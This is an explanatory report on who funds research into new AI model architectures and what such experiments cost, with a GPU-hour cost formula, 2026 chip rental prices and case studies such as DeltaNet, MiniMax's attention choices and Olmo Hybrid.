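# Who pays for research into new AI architectures, and how public and industry budgets compare

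## What research on AI architectures involves and who can pay for it

An AI architecture specifies which operations a model applies to its input, in what order, and how they connect. Researchers look for architectures that let models learn more from the same data, cost less to run, or handle tasks that existing models do badly. Since 2017 nearly all large language models have used one architecture, the transformer, or a close relative of it. Testing an alternative takes large amounts of computing power. Technology companies, venture investors, governments, universities and nonprofits can all pay for this research, but they spend very different amounts on it.

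An architecture can write sentences only after a training run sets its parameters, the numbers its operations use. During the run, the computer repeatedly feeds the model text, checks how well it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They describe the size of a run by its number of parameters and number of tokens, and the computing it needs grows roughly with the product of the two.

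### The transformer and its rivals

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers. Its characteristic operation is attention, which weighs other tokens when the model processes one. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Since the model keeps every earlier key and value, it can pick out an exact name or figure from many pages back.

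The drawback of attention is that it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that attention still trains efficiently, because graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) can make the comparisons in parallel. The problem comes later, when the model writes. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) describes how, with full attention, every new token takes more computation than the one before.

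Recurrent models keep a memory of fixed size and update it at each token, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are recurrent models whose update rule comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. For one 7-billion-parameter design, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, put the memory of an ordinary attention layer at 512 mebibytes after 32,000 tokens, compared with about one mebibyte for a recurrent layer. But a fixed memory can hold only a limited amount of information. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, tested small models on recalling items from a list of pairs. A simple recurrent memory with keys of 64 numbers began to make errors at around 60 pairs, while attention had trouble only beyond 500.

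Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent layers to keep exact recall while using fewer computing resources. The most common layout puts one attention layer after several recurrent ones. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes Zamba, which reuses a single attention module at several depths, and Hymba, which runs attention and recurrence in parallel within a layer. Some writers use "hybrid" more loosely. Batista and colleagues include Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which combine full attention with attention to a window of recent tokens but have no recurrent layers.

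Other proposals depart further from current practice. The venture firm Radical Ventures, which has backed two world-model companies, describes the main ones:

- Text diffusion models produce a whole block of text at once and refine it over several passes, where an ordinary model writes one token at a time. Their proponents expect much faster output.
- World models learn from video, sensors or interaction to predict the next state of an environment.
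- Energy-based models score complete candidate answers against a set of constraints and search for the one that scores best.

These approaches change what a model predicts, or how it reaches an answer, more than they change its layers. A text diffusion model can use a transformer, so a proposal for a "new paradigm" does not have to involve a new architecture.

### From a small test to a commercial model

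Researchers usually try an idea in a small test, then in a scaling study (a series of runs at increasing size, used to predict how the design will perform when larger), and then in a run at several billion parameters. The last stage is adoption in a large commercial model. The recurrent design DeltaNet has gone through all four stages.

Earlier recurrent memories added each new association on top of the old ones. Schlag and colleagues proposed a "delta rule" that first looks up what the memory holds for a key and then writes only the correction. If S is the memory, k the key, v the new value and β a write strength between 0 and 1, the new memory is S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ. They tested it on models of 40 and 90 million parameters, trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Two GPUs could train any of these models in under four days, which is less than 200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip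 in use for one hour). In the larger recurrent model, the rule cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 33.0 to 31.5, but the transformer, which uses attention, still did better at 29.6.

For three years DeltaNet could not be scaled up, because its training method processed tokens one at a time and left most of a modern chip idle. Yang, Wang and colleagues rearranged the mathematics so that chips could process whole chunks of text in parallel. They then trained a DeltaNet model with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, one with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and one with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Judging by parameters times tokens, each larger model needed more than twenty times as much computing as the one before it.

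The larger runs were worth the money because the results at the small size alone would have misled a funder. At 340 million parameters, DeltaNet was better than GLA, a rival recurrent design, at finding facts in documents. At 1.3 billion it was worse, because its memory had not grown as fast as GLA's. At 3 billion, DeltaNet averaged 59.8 on a set of standard tests, a little below the 62.3 of a transformer with the same training settings.

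Fair comparison also raises costs. The same team tried only one version of pure DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters because it lacked computing power, and it took several competing models' scores from an earlier paper. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) instead trained ten designs under identical conditions, each with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their design, Gated DeltaNet, adds a gate that lets the model clear its memory quickly. It scored 30.6 on retrieval from real documents, against 37.0 for the transformer, but a hybrid that contained it reached 40.1. Yang did this work as an intern at the chip maker NVIDIA.

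The next step up was a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, which Merrill and colleagues trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. That took roughly 8,000 times as much computing as the 340-million-parameter run. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a much larger hybrid, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its recurrent layers belong to the Gated DeltaNet family. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, it uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last. Purely recurrent language models have stayed far smaller, and the largest in Batista and colleagues' survey has 14 billion parameters.

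Kimi (2026) reports that Kimi K3 turns computing into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but credits several design changes together with better data and training methods, so it is hard to say how much the new layers contributed. Adopting them also took engineering outside the training run, because the usual software for reusing computation already done on a text did not suit the recurrent layers and the company had to write its own.

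A cheaper way to test a new kind of layer is to take a trained transformer, replace its attention with something that needs less computation, and train it a little more. Batista and colleagues cite one conversion that took 454 GPU-hours for a 405-billion-parameter model and another that took 18,328 for a far smaller one. The first method was tested on long text only once, on an 8-billion-parameter version, and it failed unless the researchers had converted the model on that same task. Conversion can show that a model still works with layers that need less computation, but finding out whether a new architecture learns better requires training from scratch.

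### Basic research, applied research and product development

Governments and statisticians classify research spending using the definitions in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Basic research seeks new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

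Product development covers everything from the first idea to the market, and experimental development is one possible stage of it. That stage ends when the work no longer meets the manual's five tests for R&D. The work must be novel, creative, systematic, and uncertain in its outcome, and others must be able to reproduce its results or use them in their own work.

The expected use of the results determines a run's category. Suppose a team trains a hybrid model with 1.3 billion parameters. The run is basic research if the team wants to learn which kinds of problem a recurrent memory can represent at all. The same run with the same settings is applied research if the team is looking for a way to process long legal files with less memory, and experimental development if the team uses it to choose the proportion of attention layers in a planned product. A company that retrains a settled design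 on fresh data by known methods is doing product development that involves no R&D. A funder can therefore tell little about a run's category from its size and has to ask what the run is for.

Much work on architectures is what the OECD's Frascati Manual calls oriented basic research, which is done without a specific use in mind but in a field where people expect uses to follow. A company's largest training runs are harder to classify. The manual discusses a similar case, the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, which supplies electricity while engineers learn from it. It counts only the extra cost of the station's experimental character as R&D. By that rule, only part of the cost would count for a training run that both tests a new architecture and produces a model for sale.

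### Research computing, final runs, serving and data centres

AI companies use "R&D compute" to mean all the computing that goes into developing models. This includes exploratory runs to test whether ideas work, the generation of training data, and the final training runs that produce the models a company releases. It excludes serving, which means running finished models for users. Capital spending on data centres is a separate measure, since it buys buildings, power equipment and chips that may be used for either development or serving for years afterwards.

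News reports often confuse different kinds of AI spending. The cost of a final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, because it omits the exploratory runs, including those that failed. Readers can't tell how much of a new data centre is for research unless they know what share of its chips will serve customers. Adding capital spending to computing bills can count the same money twice, because when an AI company rents chips from a cloud provider, its rent helps to repay what the provider spent on them.

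Serving models to users gives companies a reason to pay for architecture research. A layer that is cheaper to run saves money on every answer the model produces, so a firm with many users recovers the cost of the research sooner than a firm with few.

### Who pays, and in what form

Large AI companies and chip makers fund architecture research mostly in-house. NVIDIA, for example, paid for all the work on *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) and employed every author. Venture investors buy shares in start-ups (often called neolabs) that do research before they have a product. Governments give grants and run supercomputers. Universities contribute salaries, students and modest computing clusters. Nonprofit laboratories such as the Allen Institute for AI, which led the work on *Olmo Hybrid*, train models themselves. Philanthropists and their foundations mostly support other people's research.

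Cash is the most flexible form of support because it can buy machines and also pay salaries, which computing time and cloud credits cannot. Some funders give hardware. NVIDIA donated several computers to the group that devised DeltaNet, and IBM donated another, while European and Swiss public grants covered part of the research. Public computing centres award a fixed number of hours on a shared machine. Cloud companies give credits that researchers can spend only on that company's services, usually before a set date.

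Academic projects often combine several of these sources. *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of the recurrent layer in Kimi's models, was funded by a German foundation, a German government scholarship programme, the Swiss National Science Foundation and a European Commission grant. Its experiments ran on a University of Freiburg cluster and on supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain, where the European Union's EuroHPC programme had awarded the project time.

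Radical Ventures counts NVIDIA as the most active strategic investor in start-ups that develop models, ahead of any venture firm. It reports that agreements with chip makers and cloud companies for guaranteed computing have become a standard part of these start-ups' financing. In its view, access to several years of guaranteed computing now limits these laboratories more than money does. If this investor's judgement is right, two laboratories with equal funding may be able to run very different experiments.

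## Working out what an architecture experiment costs

For a first estimate of what a training run costs, a funder needs the size of the model, the amount of text, the speed the chips reach in practice and the hourly price of renting them. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply 6 × parameters × training tokens. This gives the training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.
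2. Divide by the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600. This gives GPU-hours. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.
3. Multiply the GPU-hours by the price of one GPU-hour.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

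This rule fits ordinary transformers on short texts, but it needs correcting for some other designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those count. Zamba reuses a shared attention module, whose parameters count once for each use. The rule also leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. These add roughly 6 × layers × width × text length operations per token, where width is how many numbers the model holds for each token in a layer. For a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters, 18 layers and a width of 2,048, that adds about 5% when the training texts are 2,048 tokens long and about 86% when they are 32,768 tokens long.

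The second step needs a peak speed and a utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this method to turn published training compute into dollars. They use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed of NVIDIA's H100 and H800 chips on 16-bit numbers. For a model trained with 8-bit numbers, they use 1.513 × 10¹⁵. No run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For the main stage of training, they assume a utilisation of 15% to 35%. They chose a low range because the H800 has slower memory and links between chips than the H100.

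### Three worked examples

*Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a new hybrid layer in models of two sizes on 32 H100 chips. The smaller model took about two hours to train and the larger about a day. The third example is the same size as the 7-billion-parameter hybrid that Merrill and colleagues trained, and its GPU-hours are calculated with the formula, assuming 30% utilisation.

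| Parameters and tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million, 15 billion | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 64 | about $130 |
| 1.3 billion, 100 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 768 | about $1,500 |
| 7 billion, 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 236,000 | about $470,000 |

The formula can be checked against the reported times. At 30% utilisation, it predicts 730 GPU-hours for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, or about 23 hours on 32 chips, which is close to the reported "about 1 day". For the 340-million-parameter model it predicts only 29 GPU-hours, less than half of what the run took, so the chips must have worked at about 13% of their peak. Small models give each chip less to do at a time, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the run. Rounding may also explain part of the gap, since both times are approximate.

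*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) trained larger hybrid models, with about 4 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens, using 1,700 GPU-hours for each. The GPUs were NVIDIA GH200s, which have about the same peak speed as the H100, so utilisation was about 29%, similar to the smaller run. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming 30% utilisation for a design that already has good software, from about a billion parameters upwards.

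The 7-billion-parameter estimate is still uncertain. The run costs about $0.3 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and about $1.4 million at 15% and $3. Both extremes are unlikely because each requires utilisation and price to be favourable, or unfavourable, at the same time. For each quantity, Denain and Wu give the true value a 10% chance of being below their range and a 10% chance of being above it. If utilisation and price vary independently in the way Denain and Wu assume, the run has an 80% chance of costing between about $0.4 million and $1.1 million.

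### Why a new architecture runs slowly at first

GPUs are fastest when they multiply large grids of numbers. Programmers have spent years fitting the transformer's operations to that pattern by writing kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. A new kind of layer usually starts with general-purpose code, which may send data back to memory after every small step. Such code uses the chip poorly, as DeltaNet's first training method did.

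Du and colleagues wrote a kernel for their own layer and timed it against others on one H100. FlashAttention, a heavily optimised kernel for full attention, was the fastest on short texts. As the texts grew longer, its time rose sharply, while the new layer's time rose almost in proportion to the length. The team says its kernel could still be improved, so a timing test on short texts can make a new layer look worse than it would after as much engineering as attention has had.

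Model size affects the comparison too. Baniecki and colleagues used default code to train ordinary transformers and hybrids that had three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. At 100 million parameters, the hybrid needed 2.6 GPU-hours and the transformer 1.7 for the same number of tokens, a difference of about 50%. At a little over a billion parameters, the hybrid needed 272 and the transformer 233, a difference of 17%. They attribute the extra time to an overhead that does not depend on model size. Applying the percentage from the smallest test to a large run would therefore have overestimated the GPU time the hybrid needed.

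A better kernel is worth paying for if enough computing will use it. Suppose it raises utilisation from 15% to 30%. On the 340-million-parameter run, that saves about 29 GPU-hours, which is less than $100 and not worth a day of a programmer's time. On the 7-billion-parameter run, it saves 236,000 GPU-hours, or about $470,000 at $2 an hour. A project that plans to scale up should therefore budget for improving the kernel before the large run.

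A short timing test is better than a guess about utilisation. The team trains the real model on a few chips for an hour, measures how many tokens each chip processes per second, and divides the planned number of tokens by that speed to get the total chip time. In Du and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter run, for example, each chip processed about 36,000 tokens per second. The test should use the planned text length. A run on hundreds of chips will be somewhat slower per chip because the chips have to exchange more data.

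### What chips cost to rent in late 2026

The $2 an hour used in the examples is now below the market price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. On-demand chips, which customers rent without a long commitment, had sold out. In April, the middle half of one-year contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour, typically with a quarter paid in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In late November, the H100 price was $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

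A buyer may pay much more or less than these figures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals with the rates that 34 providers advertised in the same week of October. The index covers specialised AI cloud companies and gives more weight to large rentals, so it probably reflects what bulk buyers pay. List prices can be much higher. Nebius, a specialised AI cloud company, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the price of prepaid blocks of time on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The table applies each price to the 236,000 GPU-hours of the 7-billion-parameter run.

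| Kind of price (2026) | Per H100-hour | Cost of the run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, April | $2.10–2.70 | $0.50–0.64 million | SemiAnalysis |
| Completed rentals, October | $2.74 | $0.65 million | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised rate, October | $3.53 | $0.83 million | EconoTimes |
| Nebius on demand, October | $4.50 | $1.06 million | TMTPost |
| AWS prepaid block, October | $5.97 | $1.41 million | IntuitionLabs |

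At the late-November price of $2.95, the run costs about $0.7 million at 30% utilisation, with a range from $0.6 million at 35% to $1.4 million at 15%. The $0.3 million at the bottom of the earlier range is based on 2025 prices.

The lowest prices require a one-year contract, which may not suit a research project. Renting 27 chips for a year supplies 236,000 GPU-hours, but the run would take the whole year. To finish in a month, a team needs more than 300 chips at once, and must either rent them for a short period at a higher price or find other work for them during the remaining eleven months.

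Newer chips cost more per hour but finish sooner, so it makes more sense to compare the price of the whole run. EconoTimes' late-November figures put NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour, about 3.2 times the price of an H100. Nebius's October list prices were $8.50 for a B200 and $4.50 for an H100, a ratio of 1.9. A team whose model trains two and a half times as fast on a B200 would save money by switching at Nebius's prices but lose money at EconoTimes' figures. An unfamiliar architecture may gain less from a new chip than a transformer does, because the kernels it needs may not exist for that chip yet.

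### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the cost of one successful run, but an architecture experiment requires more than that, including training other models for comparison. Du and colleagues trained eight other models from scratch alongside their own at each of two sizes. If the others took about as long to train as the new design, the nine models used roughly 7,500 GPU-hours in all, nine times as many as the new design alone.

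The next expense is tuning. The same team tried about a dozen variants of its layer at the smaller size, changing the amount of memory, the number of recent tokens it attends to and how it marks token order. Together these variants cost about as much as one run at 1.3 billion parameters. In most hybrids, finding the best places for the full-attention layers would take a new training run for each arrangement. This layer can switch between recurrence and full attention after training, so the team could compare arrangements on a single trained model.

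Repeated runs show whether a small difference between two designs is more than chance. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different model. Du and colleagues publish one run per model and say that repeated training gave consistent results. Baniecki and colleagues trained each of their larger models only once so that they could test more set-ups. Training all nine 1.3-billion-parameter models with three seeds each would take about 20,700 GPU-hours and cost about $61,000 at the late-November price.

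Papers seldom report failed jobs and early attempts, but *LinMix* includes them in its estimate of the computing time used. The project developed a way to choose the mix of training text. Its ten runs at 4 billion parameters took about 17,000 GPU-hours, 34 runs at around a billion parameters took about 8,000, and some 7,000 very small models took 6,600. Evaluation added roughly 2,000, bringing the reported experiments to about 34,000. The authors estimate that the whole project used about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

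By those figures, the project used 1.5 times as much computing as its reported experiments and 30 times as much as one of its largest runs. A budget that lists every planned run can therefore add half again for what goes wrong, but a budget for the main run alone will be far too small. Both ratios come from one project that used existing model designs and default code, so a team that has to write and debug a new kind of layer should probably allow more. At the AI companies that Denain and Wu examined, the final runs took less than a quarter of research computing.

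Applied to the study by Du and colleagues, the method gives a budget like this:

- nine models at each of two sizes: about 7,500 GPU-hours
- a dozen small variants: about 770
- half again for preliminary work and failures: about 4,100

The total is about 12,400 GPU-hours, or roughly $37,000 at $2.95 an hour. Training the new design once at 1.3 billion parameters would cost about $2,300. The budget doesn't cover repeat runs with different random seeds or the team's later work on converting existing transformers.

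Idle chips also cost money. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs, debug, and restart failed jobs. A group that rents chips by the hour can release them during these gaps, but a group that has reserved them for a year still pays for them.

Some projects also need post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions or solves problems. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours the better ones. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which chips do less efficiently. Applying the 30% assumption to this stage would therefore underestimate its cost.

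The largest cost left out of a small project's estimate is likely to be pay. A 1.3-billion-parameter training run costs less than a month of an engineer's salary, but the people who write the kernels, prepare the data and interpret the results may work on the project for a year. At 7 billion parameters, one run can cost as much as several engineers do in a year. Computing credits alone would therefore cover most of the cost of the larger project but only a small part of the smaller one.

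### One frontier-scale run

Outsiders struggle to apply the formula to the largest commercial models because the companies rarely publish enough about them. Estimates for smaller companies can also be very uncertain. Denain and Wu estimate that the Chinese company MiniMax spent about $18 million on computing for Hailuo 02, a video model, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million.

The estimate for OpenAI puts the total cost of the final training runs behind its 2024 spending at about $500 million. The resulting models include GPT-4.5. If the estimate is right, no single model's final run cost more than that total, which is about a thousand times the cost of the 7-billion-parameter example at $2 an hour. The figure is too old to use as the price of a frontier run in late 2026.

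A reader can convert a published estimate of a newer model's training compute into a cost. At 30% utilisation, every 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours, which cost about $190 million at $2 an hour and $280 million at $2.95. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2.8 billion at the late-November price of $2.95. Large developers own many of their chips or rent them on multi-year contracts, and they train on newer chips than the H100, so their own cost could differ considerably. To compare two architectures fairly at that size, a company would have to pay for two such runs.

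## Deciding when a small experiment is enough

Few funders can pay for two frontier-scale runs, so they need to know how much they can learn from a smaller experiment. Many of the techniques in today's models began with cheap experiments. But the transformer, the most valuable of these techniques, appears to save far more computing at large sizes than at small ones. Some other designs did well in small tests but fell behind in larger ones.

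### How much computing past improvements needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 techniques used in pretraining, the main stage of training, for two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each technique, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute of all the models trained for that paper, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

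Some of the compute totals are very small. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. By the cost formula, the same work would now take about 37 H100-hours and cost about $110. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no training compute, because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently and researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that its quality hasn't dropped. Such techniques can still require many chips. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of dividing a training run between chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

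Barnett examined whether legal limits on computing would slow AI research. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the techniques studied, as would a cap on total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

Among techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the total used has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware by about 2.1. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of these experiments roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median experiment in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP on about 1,000 H100s and cost about $2.8 million at the late-November price. Part of the rise may reflect the hardware researchers had rather than what they needed, since groups with more hardware ran larger experiments.

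The catalogue contains only successes, which makes research look cheaper than it is. If one idea in ten works, a funder pays for ten ideas to get one, and the other nine are missing from Barnett's figures. The totals also cover only the first paper on each technique, so DeltaNet would count as cheap despite the much larger runs that followed. Closed models are missing too, and the 36 techniques include optimisers and ways of splitting text into tokens as well as architectures. Half of the techniques fit under the cap, so much useful work can start on eight chips, but this doesn't show that half of all architecture research can finish there.

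### Gains that grow with scale

Counting techniques also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and retrain it, to measure how much compute each technique saves in reaching the same prediction error. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. A team that tests improvements one at a time and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate the combined saving.

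An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. To look for the unexplained part of that gain, the team compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in language modelling before 2017. To match the error of a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a few seconds' work for one H100, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times as much compute as a transformer. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives a gap of about 77 times.

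Whether a small experiment is enough depends on how each design's error falls as compute grows. The avoidable part of the error roughly follows a × C⁻ᵇ, where C is the training compute, a sets the starting level and b sets how fast the error falls. If two designs have the same b, one saves the same fraction of compute at every size, and a small test can measure that fraction. If the new design has a larger b, its advantage multiplies with each tenfold increase in compute. For example, if the old design needed 1.05 times as much compute as the new one in a small test, the gain would be hard to tell from chance. But if that ratio grew by a factor of 1.4 with each tenfold increase, then with 10,000 times as much compute, the new design would need only about a quarter of what the old one needs.

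Most improvements since 2017 seem to belong to the simpler case. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of them from a modern transformer, its error still fell at almost the same rate. The two large exceptions were the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The team extrapolates that these two account for 88% of the efficiency gained by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

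That figure is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to budgets many thousands of times larger. It is sensitive to the LSTM's value of b, which the team accepts better settings might have improved. The evidence that the gap widened across the tested sizes is stronger than the evidence for any particular number for 2023.

The transformer's history is fairly reassuring for a funder, because a factor of 7.9 is easy to see in a very cheap experiment. A small test would have justified paying for a larger one, though it would have greatly understated the transformer's eventual value. It is harder to judge a design that starts level with the transformer, or slightly behind, and improves faster. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody knows how many such designs researchers have dropped.

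### MiniMax's three choices of attention

Small tests can also make a design look better than it is. MiniMax began with small hybrid models that used a recurrent layer called Lightning Attention. They matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The company then built large models with the same design. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that M1 came second among open-weight models (those anyone can download) on a mathematics competition and beat all the others at understanding long texts.

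The next model, M2, went back to full attention in every layer. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* At larger scale, the hybrid had shown clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. The team designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether those tests would still predict performance in a bigger model. A separate problem with numerical precision appeared only during M1's reinforcement learning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the same account of the reasoning problem but reports no scores.

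Besides quality, another reason was that recurrent layers lacked mature software for reusing earlier computation and working with low-precision numbers. LMSYS (2025), an organisation that develops open-source AI software, describes hardware and software built around full attention as a barrier to new architectures. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that these are limits of current implementations and need not apply to every efficient form of attention. Kimi K3 shows that a company can overcome them with a different recurrent layer.

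MiniMax also tried to give M2 a cheaper design in which some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. It continued training these variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The results show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Test | Full attention | With window layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
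| Translating by following material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

A funder who saw only the first two rows would have concluded that the cheaper design performed just as well. But the evidence is weaker against some window designs than others. Sun suspects that important attention patterns form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them, so converting a trained model may have caused the losses. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes window hybrids that matched or beat full attention, with an added setting that lets a layer pay little attention to any token.

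For M3, MiniMax chose sparse attention, which keeps every earlier token available but reads only some of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small indexing step that scores earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 blocks. Ordinary attention then reads only those 2,048 tokens. The indexing step still scans the whole text, but it does much less work per token than full attention.

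This time the company used the design in a 109-billion-parameter model, which it trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens alongside a full-attention model of the same size. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU, and the full-attention model scored 67.0. On retrieval from 32,000-token texts, the sparse model scored 77.5 and the full-attention model 75.0. A second sparse model, converted from a trained transformer, roughly matched full attention overall at 128,000 tokens but scored 2.1 points lower at finding and ranking documents. Lai and colleagues still list long-text retrieval as a gap to close.

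Such a test is large but feasible. Only about 6 billion of the parameters are used for each token, so by the formula one full run would take around 100,000 H100-hours, or $300,000, less than half the cost of the 7-billion-parameter example.

At a million tokens, sparse attention cut the arithmetic in attention by a factor of 28.4, but when the team measured speed, attention ran only 14.2 times as fast when the model read a prompt and 7.6 times as fast when it wrote. The number of operations saved is therefore a poor guide to how much money is saved.

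### How well a scaling study predicted Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues' work is a rare case where outsiders can compare small tests with a large run. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, kept full attention in every fourth layer, and replaced the other attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. They left most other settings the same, and the two models had nearly equal parameter counts and training speeds.

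The hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens and its prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. The 35% figure is the safer guide to general token savings because it doesn't depend on one set of exam questions.

Alongside the large run, the team carried out a scaling study. It trained the transformer, the hybrid and a purely recurrent model at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run supplied results at five amounts of text, up to 160 tokens per parameter. The team then fitted this formula to the 35 results for each design:

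L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that remains however large N and D get. The two designs improved at statistically indistinguishable rates, but the hybrid had a lower B (83.7, compared with 94.9), so it learned more from the same text.

The study was a good guide to a model with 7 billion parameters, seven times more than any it included, but a weak basis for choosing between the designs at 32 billion. Its fitted formula predicted an error of 2.142 for the 7-billion-parameter hybrid, and the observed value was 2.136. That miss of 0.006 is much smaller than the difference of about 0.03 between the hybrid and Olmo 3. For a 32-billion-parameter transformer, the formula missed by about 0.03, as much as the difference between the designs at 7 billion.

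It also took little compute. By the cost formula, the seven runs for one design would take 2,000 to 3,000 H100-hours, depending on the model sizes, or about 1% of the 7-billion-parameter run.

Testing models at several sizes exposed errors that testing a single size would have hidden. A hybrid with Mamba2 layers beat the transformer at every size up to 760 million parameters, then lost at 1 billion. Using attention in one layer out of eight worked about as well as using it in one out of four in the smallest models, but slightly worse in the largest. The results on where to put attention layers were more consistent, and spreading them evenly was at least as good as grouping them in the middle at every size. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) likewise found at 1 billion parameters that scattering them worked better than putting them all at the start or the end.

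Very small puzzles were less informative about language. Merrill and colleagues tested whether models could follow changes to variables in a short program and then use the result to look up a value. The hybrid solved this almost perfectly, while the transformer and the recurrent model got worse as the task became harder. Without a feature that lets its recurrent memory reverse the sign of what it stores, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version fell to 57%. Yet at 1 billion parameters, the hybrid predicted language just as well without that feature. A puzzle can show what a design can compute, but that ability may not matter for ordinary text.

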